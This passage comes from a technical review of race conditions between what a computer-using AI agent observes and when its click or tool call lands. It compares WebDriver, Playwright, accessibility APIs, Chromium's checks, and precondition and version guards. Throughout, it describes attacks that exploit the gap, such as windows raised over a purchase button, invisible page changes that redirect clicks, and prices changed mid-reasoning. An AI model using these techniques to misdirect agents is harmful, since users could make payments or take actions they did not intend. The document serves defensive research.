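If an agent takes the click position from the original screen, the position can go stale during nearly the whole gap between observing the screen and clicking, or about 11 seconds for Droidrun. If a tool computes the position as part of the click command, that period can be a small fraction of a second. Jiang and colleagues note that element-level actions typically go through browser automation tools, and the most common of these still click by position. The three agents that resisted the layout changes probably did so because their tools located the element after the model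 had finished thinking. If so, the results show that computing the position this late is enough when the page changes while the model is thinking, but they don't cover changes during the click itself.

### WebDriver: a check on the element, then a click on its position

WebDriver, a web standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines commands that let an outside program control a browser. Selenium, a long-established testing tool, is built on it.

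WebDriver gives each element a reference, a string that identifies that element and no other. When a program asks for a click on an ordinary element, the browser goes through these steps:

1. Look up the reference. If the element is no longer part of the current page, return the error "stale element reference".
2. Scroll the element into view.
3. Find out what is on top at the element's centre. If it is neither the element nor something inside it, such as the text on a button, return the error "element click intercepted".
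4. Move a virtual mouse to the centre of the element's visible part, press the button and release it.

The first step fails safely, like a signal sent through a pidfd. The third catches an overlay that is already there. But the fourth step sends the click to a position, and the hit test then determines which element receives it. The Automated Tester's *How Selenium Works* describes the same order, in which the browser checks which element would receive the click, then calculates the centre and sends the events.

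The page can still change between the check and the press. According to Lucid's *Why Selenium Clicks Fail* (2020), a software company's article about its own tests, a moving element can cause the interception error or make the press and release reach the wrong elements. A change of size causes the same problem, because the click aims at the centre. In Lucid's example, a button shrinks from 750 to 75 pixels wide in one second. If its left edge stays put, a click aimed at the original centre lands 300 pixels to the right of the finished button. Lucid advises waiting until the size has settled, which works for an animation that ends but not for a page that changes again between the check and the press.

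For an entry in a drop-down list, WebDriver runs the same checks, but the browser then fires the mouse events directly at the list and changes the selection itself, so screen position doesn't affect where the events go. The standard already contains one kind of click that goes to an element, though only for a control whose behaviour the browser knows in advance. W3C (2026) published a new working draft in May, so the details may still change.

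### Playwright: a check during the click

Playwright is a newer browser automation tool, which software testers and some agents use. As Playwright's *Auto-waiting* explains, before a click it waits until several conditions hold:

- The program's description of the target matches exactly one element.
- The element is visible and enabled.
- It has kept the same position and size for at least two consecutive animation frames. On a typical display, frames are about 17 milliseconds apart.
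- It is the hit target at the point where the click will land.

If the conditions don't all hold within a time limit, the click fails with an error. Since version 1.65, according to Playwright's *Release notes*, clicks also wait while an element is "inert", meaning the page has switched off interaction with it.

Playwright used to test the hit target only before the click, as WebDriver does. In November 2021, as Playwright's *Commit Graph* records, the developer Dmitry Gozman moved that test into the click itself. The click now works as follows:

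1. Playwright attaches listeners to the page's window, which receive input events before the elements on the page do.
2. It sends the click to the calculated position, and the browser carries out the hit test.
3. The listeners compare the element that the browser has selected with the intended one. If they differ, Playwright blocks the events and tries again.
4. After the click, Playwright removes the listeners.

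Playwright's *hit target.spec* includes an automated test named for the requirement it checks, "should block all events when hit target is wrong".

Playwright still sends the click to a screen position, but a different element that has moved there can't respond to it. Playwright's listeners use the result of the real hit test, so they avoid the mismatches that Garfinkel found in Janus. For the element's identity, this is close to an atomic check-and-use.

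The check has gaps, however. Its listeners cover only the frame that contains the target. If a page embeds other pages in frames and these shift, the click can land in a frame that has no listeners, as Gozman acknowledges in notes on the change. A program can also skip the check with the "force" option. The check's purpose was to catch accidental layout shifts during software tests. It runs alongside the scripts of the page it checks, and Gozman does not claim in the notes that it would hold against a hostile page.

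### A description is closer to a name than to a handle

Playwright also refers to elements differently from WebDriver. A program usually gives it a locator, a description such as "the button named Submit", and Playwright looks for a match each time it acts. In an example from its documentation, a registration form disables its "Sign Up" button while the site checks whether a user name is free, then replaces it with a new, enabled button. Playwright clicks the new button even if the program issued the command before the replacement.

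Like a path name, a locator is resolved when it is used, so the click goes to whatever element fits the description at that time. Testers want this behavior because a test should pass however the page builds its buttons, but it is riskier for an agent. Requiring a single match protects against ambiguity, but not against a matching element that has replaced the original.

The same release notes describe a conversion from one form to the other. An agent reading a text snapshot of the page can pick an element by a short reference such as "e2", and Playwright can turn this into a locator for the button named "Submit". The locator is more useful than the reference in a test script that will be rerun later. But it doesn't record which Submit button the agent saw, so if a different dialog with its own Submit button has replaced the original one, the locator matches the new button.

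### Accessibility interfaces: pressing the control directly

People who use screen readers and similar aids need to operate software without pointing at it, so operating systems let programs operate controls directly. On macOS, a program can perform the AXPress action on a button, and Windows offers similar functions through UI Automation. The request goes to the control without a mouse pointer or a hit test, so a window raised over the button can't intercept it.

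Pressing an element directly is the closest match to an operation through a file descriptor, but it loses the hit test's protection against acting on a covered element. If an application has just put a warning over a button, a person has to deal with the warning before clicking the button. A direct press may still go through unless the application has also disabled the button.

*TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) is a set of tools that gives desktop agents access to these functions. It uses a direct press where the application supports one. Otherwise it looks for the button's text on the screen and clicks the centre of it, and as a last resort it leaves the agent to click from the screenshot. The coding agent Codex completed 50.0% of a set of macOS tasks with these tools and 41.1% without them. The gain shows that direct presses and better descriptions of the screen make agents more reliable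 in general. It does not show whether they prevent races, because the team did not test what happens when the screen changes while the agent is thinking.

Because of the fallback, an agent's protection can also vary from one click to the next. The agent may press "Reply" through the accessibility interface and then click "Send" by position because that button has no usable entry there.

| Method | How it refers to the target | Where the input goes | What happens if something covers the target |
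|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate click | Position | Position | The covering element receives the click |
| WebDriver click | Reference to one element | Position, after a check | Error, unless the cover arrives after the check |
| Playwright click | Usually a description | Position, with a check during the click | Playwright blocks the click and retries, except in some embedded frames |
| Accessibility press | Entry for one control | The control | The control still receives the press |

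### Applications that expose no elements

An agent can only address an element that the application exposes. Liu, Zhong and Shi write that accessibility data may not be enough in places such as drawing canvases, remote desktops, media timelines and image-only controls. For example, the local system represents a remote desktop as a single window containing a picture of another computer's screen. A handle to that window is valid and stable, but the agent can't use it to distinguish "Cancel" from "Delete" inside the picture.

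The results for Codex give a rough idea of how common this is. Liu, Zhong and Shi report that, without TACTILE, Codex succeeded on 45.2% of tasks whose main controls had useful accessibility data and 27.8% of tasks where crucial steps lacked it. Its overall success rate was 41.1%, so about three quarters of the tasks must have been in the first group. In the rest, the agent had to click by position at some crucial steps. The proportion could be quite different on other systems or with other software.

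Qiu, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interface Quilt* why the gaps persist. Web pages routinely expose their structure to outside programs, but many desktop and mobile applications do not, and accessibility data depends on developers providing it. Their system, which adds new controls on top of existing software, therefore works from the pixels on the screen. They demonstrated it on PowerPoint, Slack and three other applications.

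Liu, Zhong and Shi warn that accessibility entries may be incomplete, out of date or misleading. The application itself supplies these entries, whereas the kernel guarantees what a file descriptor refers to, and the file's owner can't falsify it. If the application attaches the name "Save" to the wrong control, a direct press on "Save" will activate that wrong control every time.

### Elements that the page rebuilds or reuses

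Many pages delete an element and create an identical-looking one when they refresh part of their content. A WebDriver reference to the old element then produces a "stale" error, even though a working button is in the same place. The error is safe, but on a page that keeps rebuilding itself, the agent may never get to click. A locator avoids this problem by accepting the replacement, but it doesn't check whether the new button does the same thing. That is a reasonable risk for a link to the next page of search results, but for a payment, it is better for the action to fail so that the agent looks again.

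The opposite fault occurs when a page reuses an element for different content, for instance by changing the picture and link of a promotion in a carousel. Phone apps commonly do this with long lists, where a row that scrolls off the top returns at the bottom with new contents. A reference to the row stays valid but now leads to a different message or contact. A handle like a pidfd would not help, because the reference already identifies the element itself, and the browser or operating system still treats it as the same element.

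In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use resisted all three carousels, probably because each promotion had its own element. A carousel built differently could give a different result. Jiang and colleagues also caution that changes to identifiers, visibility or hit testing can affect element-bound actions.

### The same button with a different effect

None of these methods would stop the purchase on the ticket page in those tests, where only the price changes. The button would pass WebDriver's checks that it is connected and uncovered, and Playwright's check that it receives the click. An accessibility press would reach it directly. The next page doesn't show the new price, so the agent can't notice the mistake there either.

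A description can catch a changed label that a handle misses. If a page turns its "Save" button into a "Delete" button, a WebDriver reference still points to it and the click goes through. A locator for the button named "Save" no longer finds a match, so the click fails. But a locator checks only what its description mentions, and a site can change where a link leads or what a button's script does without changing the name. To stay within the user's $600 limit, the purchase would need a precondition on the price as well as the reference to the button.

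## Letting the browser or operating system check and click in one step

To keep a ticket purchase within $600, a system has to check the price and click the button with no gap in between. An agent's own software can't do this because it checks the page with one command and clicks with another. The browser and the operating system are better placed to do it because they deliver the click and determine what receives it.

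### Where a click finds its target

On a desktop, the hit test happens in stages. The window system finds the topmost window at the click position. If that is a browser window, the browser determines which frame is there (the main page or a page embedded in it). The frame's renderer, the process that lays out and draws the page, then finds the element at that position.

A checker outside this chain has to reconstruct the result and can get it wrong. Xu's defence compared lists of open windows, but the lists didn't record which window was on top, so it missed the window that rose over the purchase button. GNOME, Ubuntu's desktop, draws notification banners in its compositor, the program that combines all the windows into the picture on the screen, so the lists left out those banners too. The compositor doesn't need such a list because it positions the windows and banners itself.

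The compositor can also prevent some changes. It always keeps GNOME's dock, the bar of application icons, above ordinary windows. In Xu's pilot test, a malicious window never intercepted a click on a dock icon, but the same kind of window intercepted all 45 clicks on a button inside the browser.

The renderer normally runs a page's scripts one task at a time, on the same thread that performs the hit test. If it compared the element and delivered the click within a single task, no script on that page could run between the two steps. The page would pause only for the comparison, as it already does whenever the renderer recalculates the layout.

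The single step has to last until the click takes effect. A click is a press followed by a release, and a page's scripts can respond to the press before the release. Jiang and colleagues warn that a page can change during an action as well as just before it.

### Freezing part of a page, or attaching a condition to the click

Jiang and colleagues propose two new browser functions but do not report implementing either. Both would be optional, so ordinary browsing would not change.

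One option is a brief freeze. The agent's software would name part of a page, such as one frame or the area around a button, and the browser would temporarily hold back changes to the elements there, style changes that affect layout, and new overlays. The rest of the page would remain usable.

Write s_R(t) for the state of the frozen region R at time t, v for the start of the freeze and c for the moment when the click takes effect. The freeze ensures that

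s_R(t) = s_R(v) for every t from v to c.

Freezing the page doesn't undo changes made between the screenshot and v, so the agent's software has to check the region after the freeze begins. If it checked first, the page could still change between the check and the freeze. A program that opens a file before checking it follows the same rule.

The freeze would have to last only as long as the check and the click. The defence by Jiang and colleagues ran these two commands in about 0.13 seconds, roughly a fiftieth of the mean gap that Xu measured between screenshot and click. The short duration matters because Jiang and colleagues argue that pausing a page while an agent computes its next action would conflict with how modern websites work.

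But even a short freeze could cause trouble, because scripts often change an element and immediately read back its new size or position. If the browser delayed or discarded the change, the script would read an old value and might malfunction. Jiang and colleagues don't specify whether the browser should delay or discard such changes.

Their other proposal is to submit the click together with a precondition, which could cover the target element's identity, its position and size, or a digest of its relevant attributes. A digest is a short code computed from some data, and in practice it changes whenever the data does. The browser would click only if the precondition still held. Otherwise it would return an error showing what had failed, and the agent would look at the page again and make a new plan.

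For the ticket page, this could work as follows:

1. The agent's software records the purchase button's identity and a digest that includes the displayed price of $500.
2. While the model is thinking, the displayed price rises to $700.
3. The software submits the click with the recorded identity and digest.
4. The browser finds the same button but a different digest, so it returns an error and doesn't click.

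The identity test has to apply to the element that the hit test selects. When an advertisement covers a link, the link still exists with the same position and size, so a test of the link alone would pass.

Freezing the page lets the agent's software run any check that is quick enough, including a comparison of screenshots. With a precondition, the browser can test only the kinds of condition its developers have built in, but it never has to stop the page and wait for another program.

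### Does the whole operating system have to stop?

Xu argues that true atomicity at the operating system's input layer is impossible without freezing the entire system. A model needs several seconds to reason about a screenshot, and a freeze that long would disrupt running applications.

This is a good argument against holding the screen still from the screenshot to the click. But with validation at commit, the agent reasons before the atomic step begins, so only the final check and the click have to happen as one step.

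Xu's definition of the fault compares only the moment of the screenshot with the moment the click arrives. The fault therefore could not occur if the system delivered a click only when the intended element would receive it.

Xu's claim is stronger for an operating system acting alone, because its input layer generally handles windows and has no information about what the elements inside them mean. The operating system could have stopped the clicks that landed on a raised window, but not those that Xu redirected through an invisible change to the web page, because the browser was still the right window and only the browser could have tested the element.

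### What happens when the interface waits

Chen and Wang tested how much an agent gains if the interface waits for it. They ran the same tasks under three conditions:

- **Paused:** The task stands still while the agent thinks and acts.
- **Replay:** The agent receives the same changing images as in a live run, at the same times, but an action that was right for the first image still counts as a success.
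- **Live:** The task keeps changing, and the action must be right when the application receives it.

Replay separates two possible causes of failure. If new images confused the model, it would fail in both Replay and Live. If it fails only in Live, the right action or target changed, or the opportunity passed, before the action arrived.

The table shows the number of successes in 100 trials for a baseline agent.

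| Task | Paused | Replay | Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click a notification before it disappears | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Click a balloon drifting at 8 pixels per second | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Buy or sell according to a signal that reverses after 2 seconds | 100 | 100 | 0 |

In the notification task, the agent running on Qwen3.8-27B needed 5.3 seconds, but the notification disappeared after 4. In the other two tasks, the agent met the deadline but failed because the balloon had moved or the signal had reversed. Another agent, which used separate steps to plan an action and locate its target, scored 96% in Replay and 29% in Live.

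The contrast is sharp partly because Chen and Wang designed the tasks to change while the model was thinking. They also gave an agent each timing test only after it had passed the paused version, so the high paused scores are weak evidence of its general ability. The drop from Replay to Live is still good evidence, since the agent had the same images at the same times in both.

The paused scores show what a complete freeze could achieve in a simulation. A real market or a website's server would keep running while the agent works. In Replay, an order based on the old signal counts as correct even though it would be wrong in a live market.

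Testing a precondition when the action arrived would have turned wrong actions into refusals, which is a real gain when the wrong action is a sale or a payment. It would not have raised the Live scores by itself, because the agent would still have to find the balloon again or respond to the new signal.

In a further test, Chen and Wang fixed when the model was called, when the software committed to the click and when the click arrived. They varied only which image supplied the click position. With the balloon moving at 4, 8 or 16 pixels per second, clicks based on the first image always missed, while clicks based on the latest image always hit. The seconds the model took to respond caused no misses as long as the software updated the position at the end.

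Even a recent image is not quite enough, because a click or an order takes time to arrive. Chen and Wang designed a variant of the trading task that delays delivery by up to 40 milliseconds and changes nothing else. If the signal reverses during the delay, an order that was right when the software sent it is wrong by the time the application receives it. A check on receipt would catch this reversal, which happens too late for a check before sending to detect.

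### Defences built for human users

In clickjacking, a website hides or disguises a sensitive button so that a person clicks it by mistake. Tapjacking is the equivalent on a phone. Several defences against these attacks run in the browser or operating system and check conditions at or near the moment of the click.

Lin-Shung Huang and colleagues proposed one of the most thorough defences of this kind, InContext, in 2012. A website marks its sensitive elements, such as a payment button. When the user clicks on one, the browser compares that part of the screen with a picture of the element drawn on its own. The browser doesn't deliver the click if the two differ, for example because something covers the button. InContext can also reject a click that comes too soon after the element has appeared or changed. In user studies with 2,064 participants, the team's attacks succeeded between 43% and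 98% of the time without InContext, which was very effective against several of them.

Android has a simpler filter that an app can turn on for sensitive buttons. If another app's visible window covers the touched point, the system marks the touch event and the button ignores the touch. An attacker can get around the original version by covering the text around a button and leaving the button itself clear. Later versions of Android can also report that a window is partly covered. Since Android 12, the system itself blocks many touches that would pass through another app's overlay, with exceptions such as trusted system windows.

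Intersection Observer v2, which Chrome introduced in 2019, reports to a web page whether an element is really visible. The browser checks that nothing covers the element and that no visual effect disguises it. An embedded payment page can then reject a click if its button has not been visible for long enough. When the browser can't be certain, it may report a visible element as hidden, but it is not supposed to report a hidden element as visible. The reports come at least 100 milliseconds apart, so the page accepts or rejects a click based on a slightly earlier check.

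These defences suggest that a browser or operating system could check a click while delivering it, without stopping everything else. They would protect an agent poorly if applied unchanged, for two reasons.

One is the question they ask about time. A person watches the screen continuously and will usually notice a new window within a second or so. Human-oriented defences therefore require that the region has stayed the same for some short period δ before the click:

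s_R(t) = s_R(c) for every t from c − δ to c.

An agent might not look at the screen again before clicking. In Xu's tests, the malicious window appeared one second after the screenshot and the agent clicked about three seconds later. By then the window had been visible long enough for a person to notice, so a defence with a δ of one second would have accepted the click. To protect the agent, δ would have to cover the whole time between the screenshot and the click, or the browser would have to compare the current state with the one the agent saw.

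According to Xu, an attacker needs visually convincing content to deceive a person, but a race against an agent requires only that the screen change after the agent takes its screenshot.

The other reason is that these defences protect the application that receives the click. A bank, for example, marks its own payment button as sensitive and refuses doubtful clicks on it. When an agent's click lands in the wrong application, that application may be the malicious one, and its developer has no reason to refuse the click. Android's filter would not stop the attack by Qian and colleagues, because the app that wrongly received the agent's tap was in front and nothing covered it.

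### What Chromium checks before an agent's click

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, has an "actor" component that carries out a model's actions on web pages. According to its published code (Chromium, 2025), the browser runs a "time of use" validation immediately before an action and returns an error if the validation fails.

For a click by position, the check works as follows:

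1. The browser keeps a structured record of the page from the last observation, including elements and their positions.
2. Before the click, it looks up the position in this record to find out which element was there. It also checks that the position still belongs to the same frame, or to one that the browser draws together with it.
3. It sends the action to the renderer along with the recorded element's identifier and, where available, its position and size, as Chromium's browser-side code shows.
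4. The renderer performs a hit test on the live page. The click passes if it would land on the recorded element or on something inside it.

This resembles the precondition that Jiang and colleagues propose. The browser submits the action with its expected target, and the component that performs the hit test compares that target with the element the action would hit. The component also returns errors that distinguish a destroyed element from one that has been replaced or covered.

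However, Chromium's renderer code makes the most important refusals only when a feature switch for TOCTOU validation is on. With the switch off, Chromium logs that the wrong element is at the position and clicks anyway.

| What Chromium finds | Switch on | Switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The click position now leads to a different frame | Refuses | Refuses |
| A different element is at the click position | Refuses | Logs it and clicks |
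| Something covers the element chosen by identifier | Refuses | Logs it and clicks |
| The element chosen by identifier has left the page | Refuses | Refuses |
| The element chosen by identifier has moved outside its recorded area | Logs it and clicks | Logs it and clicks |
| For a click by position, there is no earlier observation to compare | Logs it and clicks | Logs it and clicks |

With the switch on, the check should detect Xu's invisible page change, a transparent element that altered no pixels, because the live hit test would select that element instead of the purchase button. A window raised over the browser shouldn't receive the click, because Chromium sends the click directly to the page rather than through the window system.

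The check can miss a change inside the recorded element because the record is less detailed than the live page. If a whole news item is recorded as one element, the check would miss an advertisement inserted into it. The protection also depends on the browser's last observation being the one the model used. If the browser stored a newer observation while the model was still working from an older image, the browser would compare the click with a version of the page the model had never received.

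The check also isn't fully atomic. In Chromium's code for clicks, validation stores the target and its position, and a separate step sends the click. That step requires an earlier validation, but not one immediately before it, and it doesn't repeat the comparison when it passes the target on. In one configuration, the browser sends the renderer one message to validate the click and another to carry it out. The browser checks the frame again between the two messages, but not the element.

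Chromium's check is therefore still re-verification, though it happens inside the browser and uses the real hit test. Because the check and the click are separate messages, the page's scripts can intervene between them. They could not if the renderer ran both steps within one task.

Chromium's developers had begun work on this before Jiang and colleagues published their proposals. In version 139, Chromium's *page_tool.cc* already compared the frame at the click position with the one in the last observation. The source tree now also contains an automated test file for TOCTOU problems with pop-ups. Another Chromium test sends a click to an element that doesn't exist and checks that this returns an error and that the page received no click.

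The actor component is part of Chromium, so an outside agent that clicks through WebDriver doesn't benefit from its checks. Such agents still lack the general browser function that Jiang and colleagues ask for.

### Hostile pages, remote servers and repeated refusals

A browser can guarantee which element receives a click, but not what that element does. If a hostile site changed the script behind a button, Chromium's comparison would still pass, because it tests only the element's identity. A digest of the button's attributes might reveal a changed link, but not a script that behaves differently on the next press. If a site draws its buttons on a canvas, the hit test can't tell them apart, because the whole canvas is one element.

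Freezing a page doesn't stop data on the server from changing. If an airline raises a price on its server while the page still shows the old one, a precondition on the displayed price will pass, so the server still has to check the price itself.

For errors that get through, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the agent observe the result after each action and have a model judge whether it matches the intended step. If it doesn't, the agent would treat the step as a failure and plan again. This could stop one mistake from leading to others, but it happens too late to prevent a payment. It also adds an observation and a model call to every action, and the model's judgement can vary from run to run.

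If a page keeps replacing its button, the browser or operating system could keep refusing the click and stop the agent from ever finishing the task. A strict re-check has the same problem.

Chromium's developers evidently had to consider this cost. According to comments in the renderer code, it should return an error for a moved element only once Chromium supports retrying failed tasks. Until then, the code logs the movement and lets the click through. According to a comment in the browser code, the lookup in the recorded page mishandles some unusual shapes, and more checks are needed to avoid dropping actions unnecessarily. For those shapes, the recorded page and the live hit test could disagree even though nothing had changed.

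Website owners could make refusals rarer. Jiang and colleagues recommend that sites avoid needless layout changes, keep their controls stable, and place advertisements away from the main buttons. Those changes would help people as well as agents, but only on sites whose owners want the agent to succeed.

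## Which condition the check should test

A browser or server that can check and act in one step still needs a condition to check. If the condition is too strict, it stops the agent for no reason, and if it is too loose, it lets mistakes through. Take the plane ticket from Jiang and colleagues, which costs $500 when the model reads the page and which the agent may buy for up to $600. The system could allow the purchase only if

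- nothing at all has changed since the model read the page,
- the ticket offer hasn't changed, or
- the ticket still costs $600 or less.

The conditions about change are tests of freshness, meaning whether the agent's information is still current. The $600 limit is a precondition on the facts that make the purchase acceptable, and it can hold even if the agent's information is out of date.

### One purchase under each condition

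With s_c and s_u again standing for the states at check and use, let o(s) be the ticket offer in state s, including its description and price, and p(s) the price alone. The conditions are then

s_u = s_c,

o(s_u) = o(s_c),

p(s_u) ≤ 600.

If nothing has changed, the offer is the same, and if the offer is the same, the price is still within the limit, provided the model read it correctly. The table shows the result of checking each condition when something changes while the model is thinking.

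| Change | Nothing has changed | The offer has not changed | Price is at most $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement changes | Refuse | Buy | Buy |
| The ticket's description changes | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |
| The price rises from $500 to $550 | Refuse | Refuse | Buy |
| The price rises from $500 to $700 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

All three conditions prevent the purchase at $700. Only the price limit allows the one at $550, which the user would accept. The limit would also stop the purchase if the ticket had cost $700 from the start and the model had misread the price. A freshness check couldn't detect that mistake because nothing would have changed.

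The changed description is harder to judge. If the airline has corrected a spelling mistake, refusing the click is only a nuisance. If it has changed "refundable" to "non-refundable", the user may no longer want the ticket, and a condition that tests only the price won't detect the change.

Some preconditions are also hard to test. In another of Jiang and colleagues' cases, the user tells the agent to buy a share if its price is rising, and the price drops just before the purchase. The current price alone doesn't show whether the price is rising, so the check must also use earlier prices.

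### Version conflicts and decision conflicts

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe a similar case. An agent with a £100 refund limit proposes to refund £80 for a defective product and waits for someone to approve the refund. Meanwhile, the customer might change their display name or receive the refund from someone else, or the company might lower the limit to £90 or £50. Each change gives some record a new version number, which Lyu, Ren and colleagues call a version conflict. Only the refund from someone else and the £50 limit are also decision conflicts, because they affect the case for the agent's refund.

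The ATR system stores the conditions that justify a pending action. When a record changes, it rechecks only the conditions that depend on that record. It then keeps the action, updates details such as the customer's name, has the agent replan, or blocks the action.

In 210,000 runs, ATR always made the right choice. A simpler system that replanned after every version change was just as safe, but it also replanned in all 84,000 runs in which the change was harmless. The runs repeat only 15 cases, and the rules that defined each case also determined the correct answer. The results therefore show that ATR applies its conditions correctly, but they don't show whether developers will think of the right conditions.

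### The three conditions on a real database

Zheng and colleagues compared the three conditions using their system, ShiftGuard. They tested 16 operations that an agent might carry out for an IT department, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. The operations were scripted and ran on a PostgreSQL database, with no clicks, screen or web page involved.

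One operation approves a snapshot, a saved copy of some data, for wider use. The agent sees that the snapshot has passed validation and that its record is at version 17. Before the agent's change takes effect, another program may do one of the following:

- mark the validation as failed, which raises the version to 18 and should stop the operation
- update an audit field in the record, which also raises the version to 18 but is harmless
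- write a note elsewhere in the database, which is harmless and leaves the record at version 17

The team used a counter that rises with changes across the database to test whether anything had changed, and the record's version number to test whether that record had changed. For the precondition, they listed the facts that the operation required. In each case, a single database statement tested the condition and performed the write. They compared these atomic guards with a separate check before the write and with no check.

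In the main test, the team timed the other program's change for the worst moment, which for the separate check was just after the check finished. Each method made 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 involved a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless change and 320 no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes, share of all decisions | Harmless changes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then write | 45.5% | 0% |
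| Atomic: nothing has changed | 0% | 100% |
| Atomic: the record has not changed | 0% | 80% |
| Atomic: the precondition holds | 0% | 0% |

The 45.5% figure is 1,600 divided by 3,520. The separate check therefore let through every harmful change, because each one came after the check ran.

That result doesn't show how often a separate check fails in ordinary use. In other runs, the changes arrived at random times while scripted agents waited up to 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. Without a check, up to 66.0% of attempts were unsafe in one of the busiest settings. With the separate check, at most 0.2% were unsafe in any setting. As with clicks, the short gap left after the check matters most if someone can choose when the change happens.

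The 80% figure also depends on the mix of harmless changes the team chose. Of the 1,600 changes, 1,280 altered the record and 320 altered something else. The version test blocked exactly those 1,280, so a database with a different mix would give a different percentage.

Unnecessary refusals greatly reduced how much the agents completed. In 1,920 decisions the agent's action was still safe, because the change was harmless or there was none. The precondition allowed all of these actions, the version test allowed 640, and the test for any change allowed 320. With random timing, 16 programs making changes and 70% of the changes harmless, the agents safely completed 77.8% of their attempts with the precondition, 33.5% with the version test and 3.5% with the test for any change.

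A precondition also lets the system tell the agent why it refused an action. Zheng and colleagues tested different refusal messages on four small models, in cases where a harmful change had caused the refusal and any retry would have been unsafe. The models retried in 48.2% of cases when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate fell to 26.6% when they saw the current record, to 5.2% when the message also explained that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named that precondition. The database would have refused the retries too, but an agent that understands the refusal wastes less time.

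### Where the version number comes from

A version test compares the current version with the one the agent read, so something has to store the earlier number. In some of the experiments, the model wrote it into its proposed action. Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 such proposals from three small models against the database. The version test allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the model's number, but none when it used a number that the agent's software had recorded at the time of reading.

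The failures came from models that miscopied the version number. Suppose the model sees version 17 but writes 18. If validation then fails, the record moves to version 18, the two numbers match, and the database approves a snapshot that failed validation.

In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and 14.7% of its decisions were unsafe. Since it supplied a third of the proposals, it accounts for nearly all of the 4.9% overall unsafe rate. The Qwen and Gemma models usually copied the number correctly and had unsafe rates of no more than 1.1%. Larger models might make the mistake less often, but ordinary software can store the number, so there is little reason to rely on a model to copy it.

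For an agent that works from screenshots, the software has to do this anyway, because a screenshot doesn't normally show a version number.

### What a precondition leaves out

A precondition protects only against the dangers that somebody thought to include. Zheng and colleagues tested five that their preconditions did not cover:

- someone had approved a newer snapshot of the same data
- the approval for granting a role had expired
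- another process had started replacing the same password or key
- a new job had begun to depend on a file that the agent was about to delete
- the agent wanted to give a job more computing power than remained available

In all 20 trials of each danger, the precondition held and the database made the unsafe change. The version test blocked the first three dangers because they altered the record that the agent had read. It missed the new dependency and the exhausted capacity, which the database stored in other tables. The test for any change missed them too, because its counter didn't cover those tables. Even a test for any change therefore detects only the changes that the system tracks.

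Lyu, Ren and colleagues found much the same when they removed the link between a fact and the action that depended on it. With the link missing in 1%, 5% and 10% of unsafe cases, ATR wrongly allowed the action in 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of all unsafe cases, because nothing else caught the error.

One way to avoid listing every danger is to apply the version test to everything the agent has read. Liu, Chen and colleagues built such a system for coding agents that work on shared files (*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, 2026). It rejects an agent's edit if any file the agent has read has since changed, and returns the current version so the agent can try again. On one benchmark with Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using this system passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for agents that worked on separate copies and merged them afterwards.

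This approach needs a complete record of what the agent relied on. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that atomic version checks give the same result as agents taking turns, provided that every proposed change records everything it depended on. It adds that this requirement is the hard part for agents based on language models. An agent that reads whole screenshots has in a sense read everything on them, and a version check covering all of it would again stop the agent whenever an advertisement changed.

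The model could instead judge whether a change matters. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and lets it repair only the affected part of its work. In 5% of trials, the agent misjudged whether a notification was relevant. However, the agent's actions take effect immediately and the system reverses them later if necessary, which would be little use for a non-refundable ticket. Consulting the model just before a click would also reopen the gap between the check and the click.

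### Fusing the check and the action into one tool

*Mind the Gap* is the main title of both the Android study by Qian and colleagues and an earlier paper by Lilienthal and Hong (2025). The earlier paper examined agents that act by calling tools, which are functions such as "read the calendar" or "send a message", instead of by clicking. Such an agent may call one tool to check something, process the result, and then call another to act on it.

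To measure how common this is, they built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark that simulates banking, travel booking, office work and messaging on Slack. They removed prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, leaving 66. They labelled 56 of these potentially vulnerable because an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged.

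They tried three defences on an agent running on GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tools detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- Fusing a risky pair into one tool cut the average time between the check and the action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks.

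With all three in place, the share of completed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If each of the 66 tasks ran once, that is a drop from about eight tasks to about five. These figures count opportunities for a race, not successful attacks.

The remaining 0.07-second gap suggests that the fused tools are not atomic, although Lilienthal and Hong describe them that way. The tool still makes two calls, and another user could change the data between them unless the service prevents it. Fusing removes the model's thinking time from the gap, as re-verification does for clicks. Since the model no longer sees the result of the check before the tool acts, the tool's code has to apply the condition. A tool that fetches the ticket price and then buys the ticket will enforce the $600 limit only if its code compares the price with $600.

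### Testing a fact at its source

A precondition that tests the right condition can still miss a change if it reads from an outdated copy of the data. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, the database statement checked whether the agent had permission, but it read this from a copy that the system updated only occasionally. The check missed every withdrawal of permission during the gap, just as if the precondition had not included permission.

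In another test, the software looked up the permission at its source, but in a separate step before the write. That led to unsafe writes in 9.1% of decisions, which matches the share of trials in which someone withdrew permission.

Checking a fact and acting on it in a single database statement may not be enough if the fact is in another table. Zheng and colleagues added a check for new dependencies to the statement that deletes a file. It blocked the deletion if another program had already finished recording a dependency. But if the other program was still recording one when the deletion started, the statement could use an older view of the table, and in all 100 trials it deleted a file that was in use. They fixed this by making both programs lock the file's record before checking or changing anything. With the lock, none of the 100 deletions went through, and in trials with no dependency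 the median deletion time rose only from 2.11 to 2.31 milliseconds.

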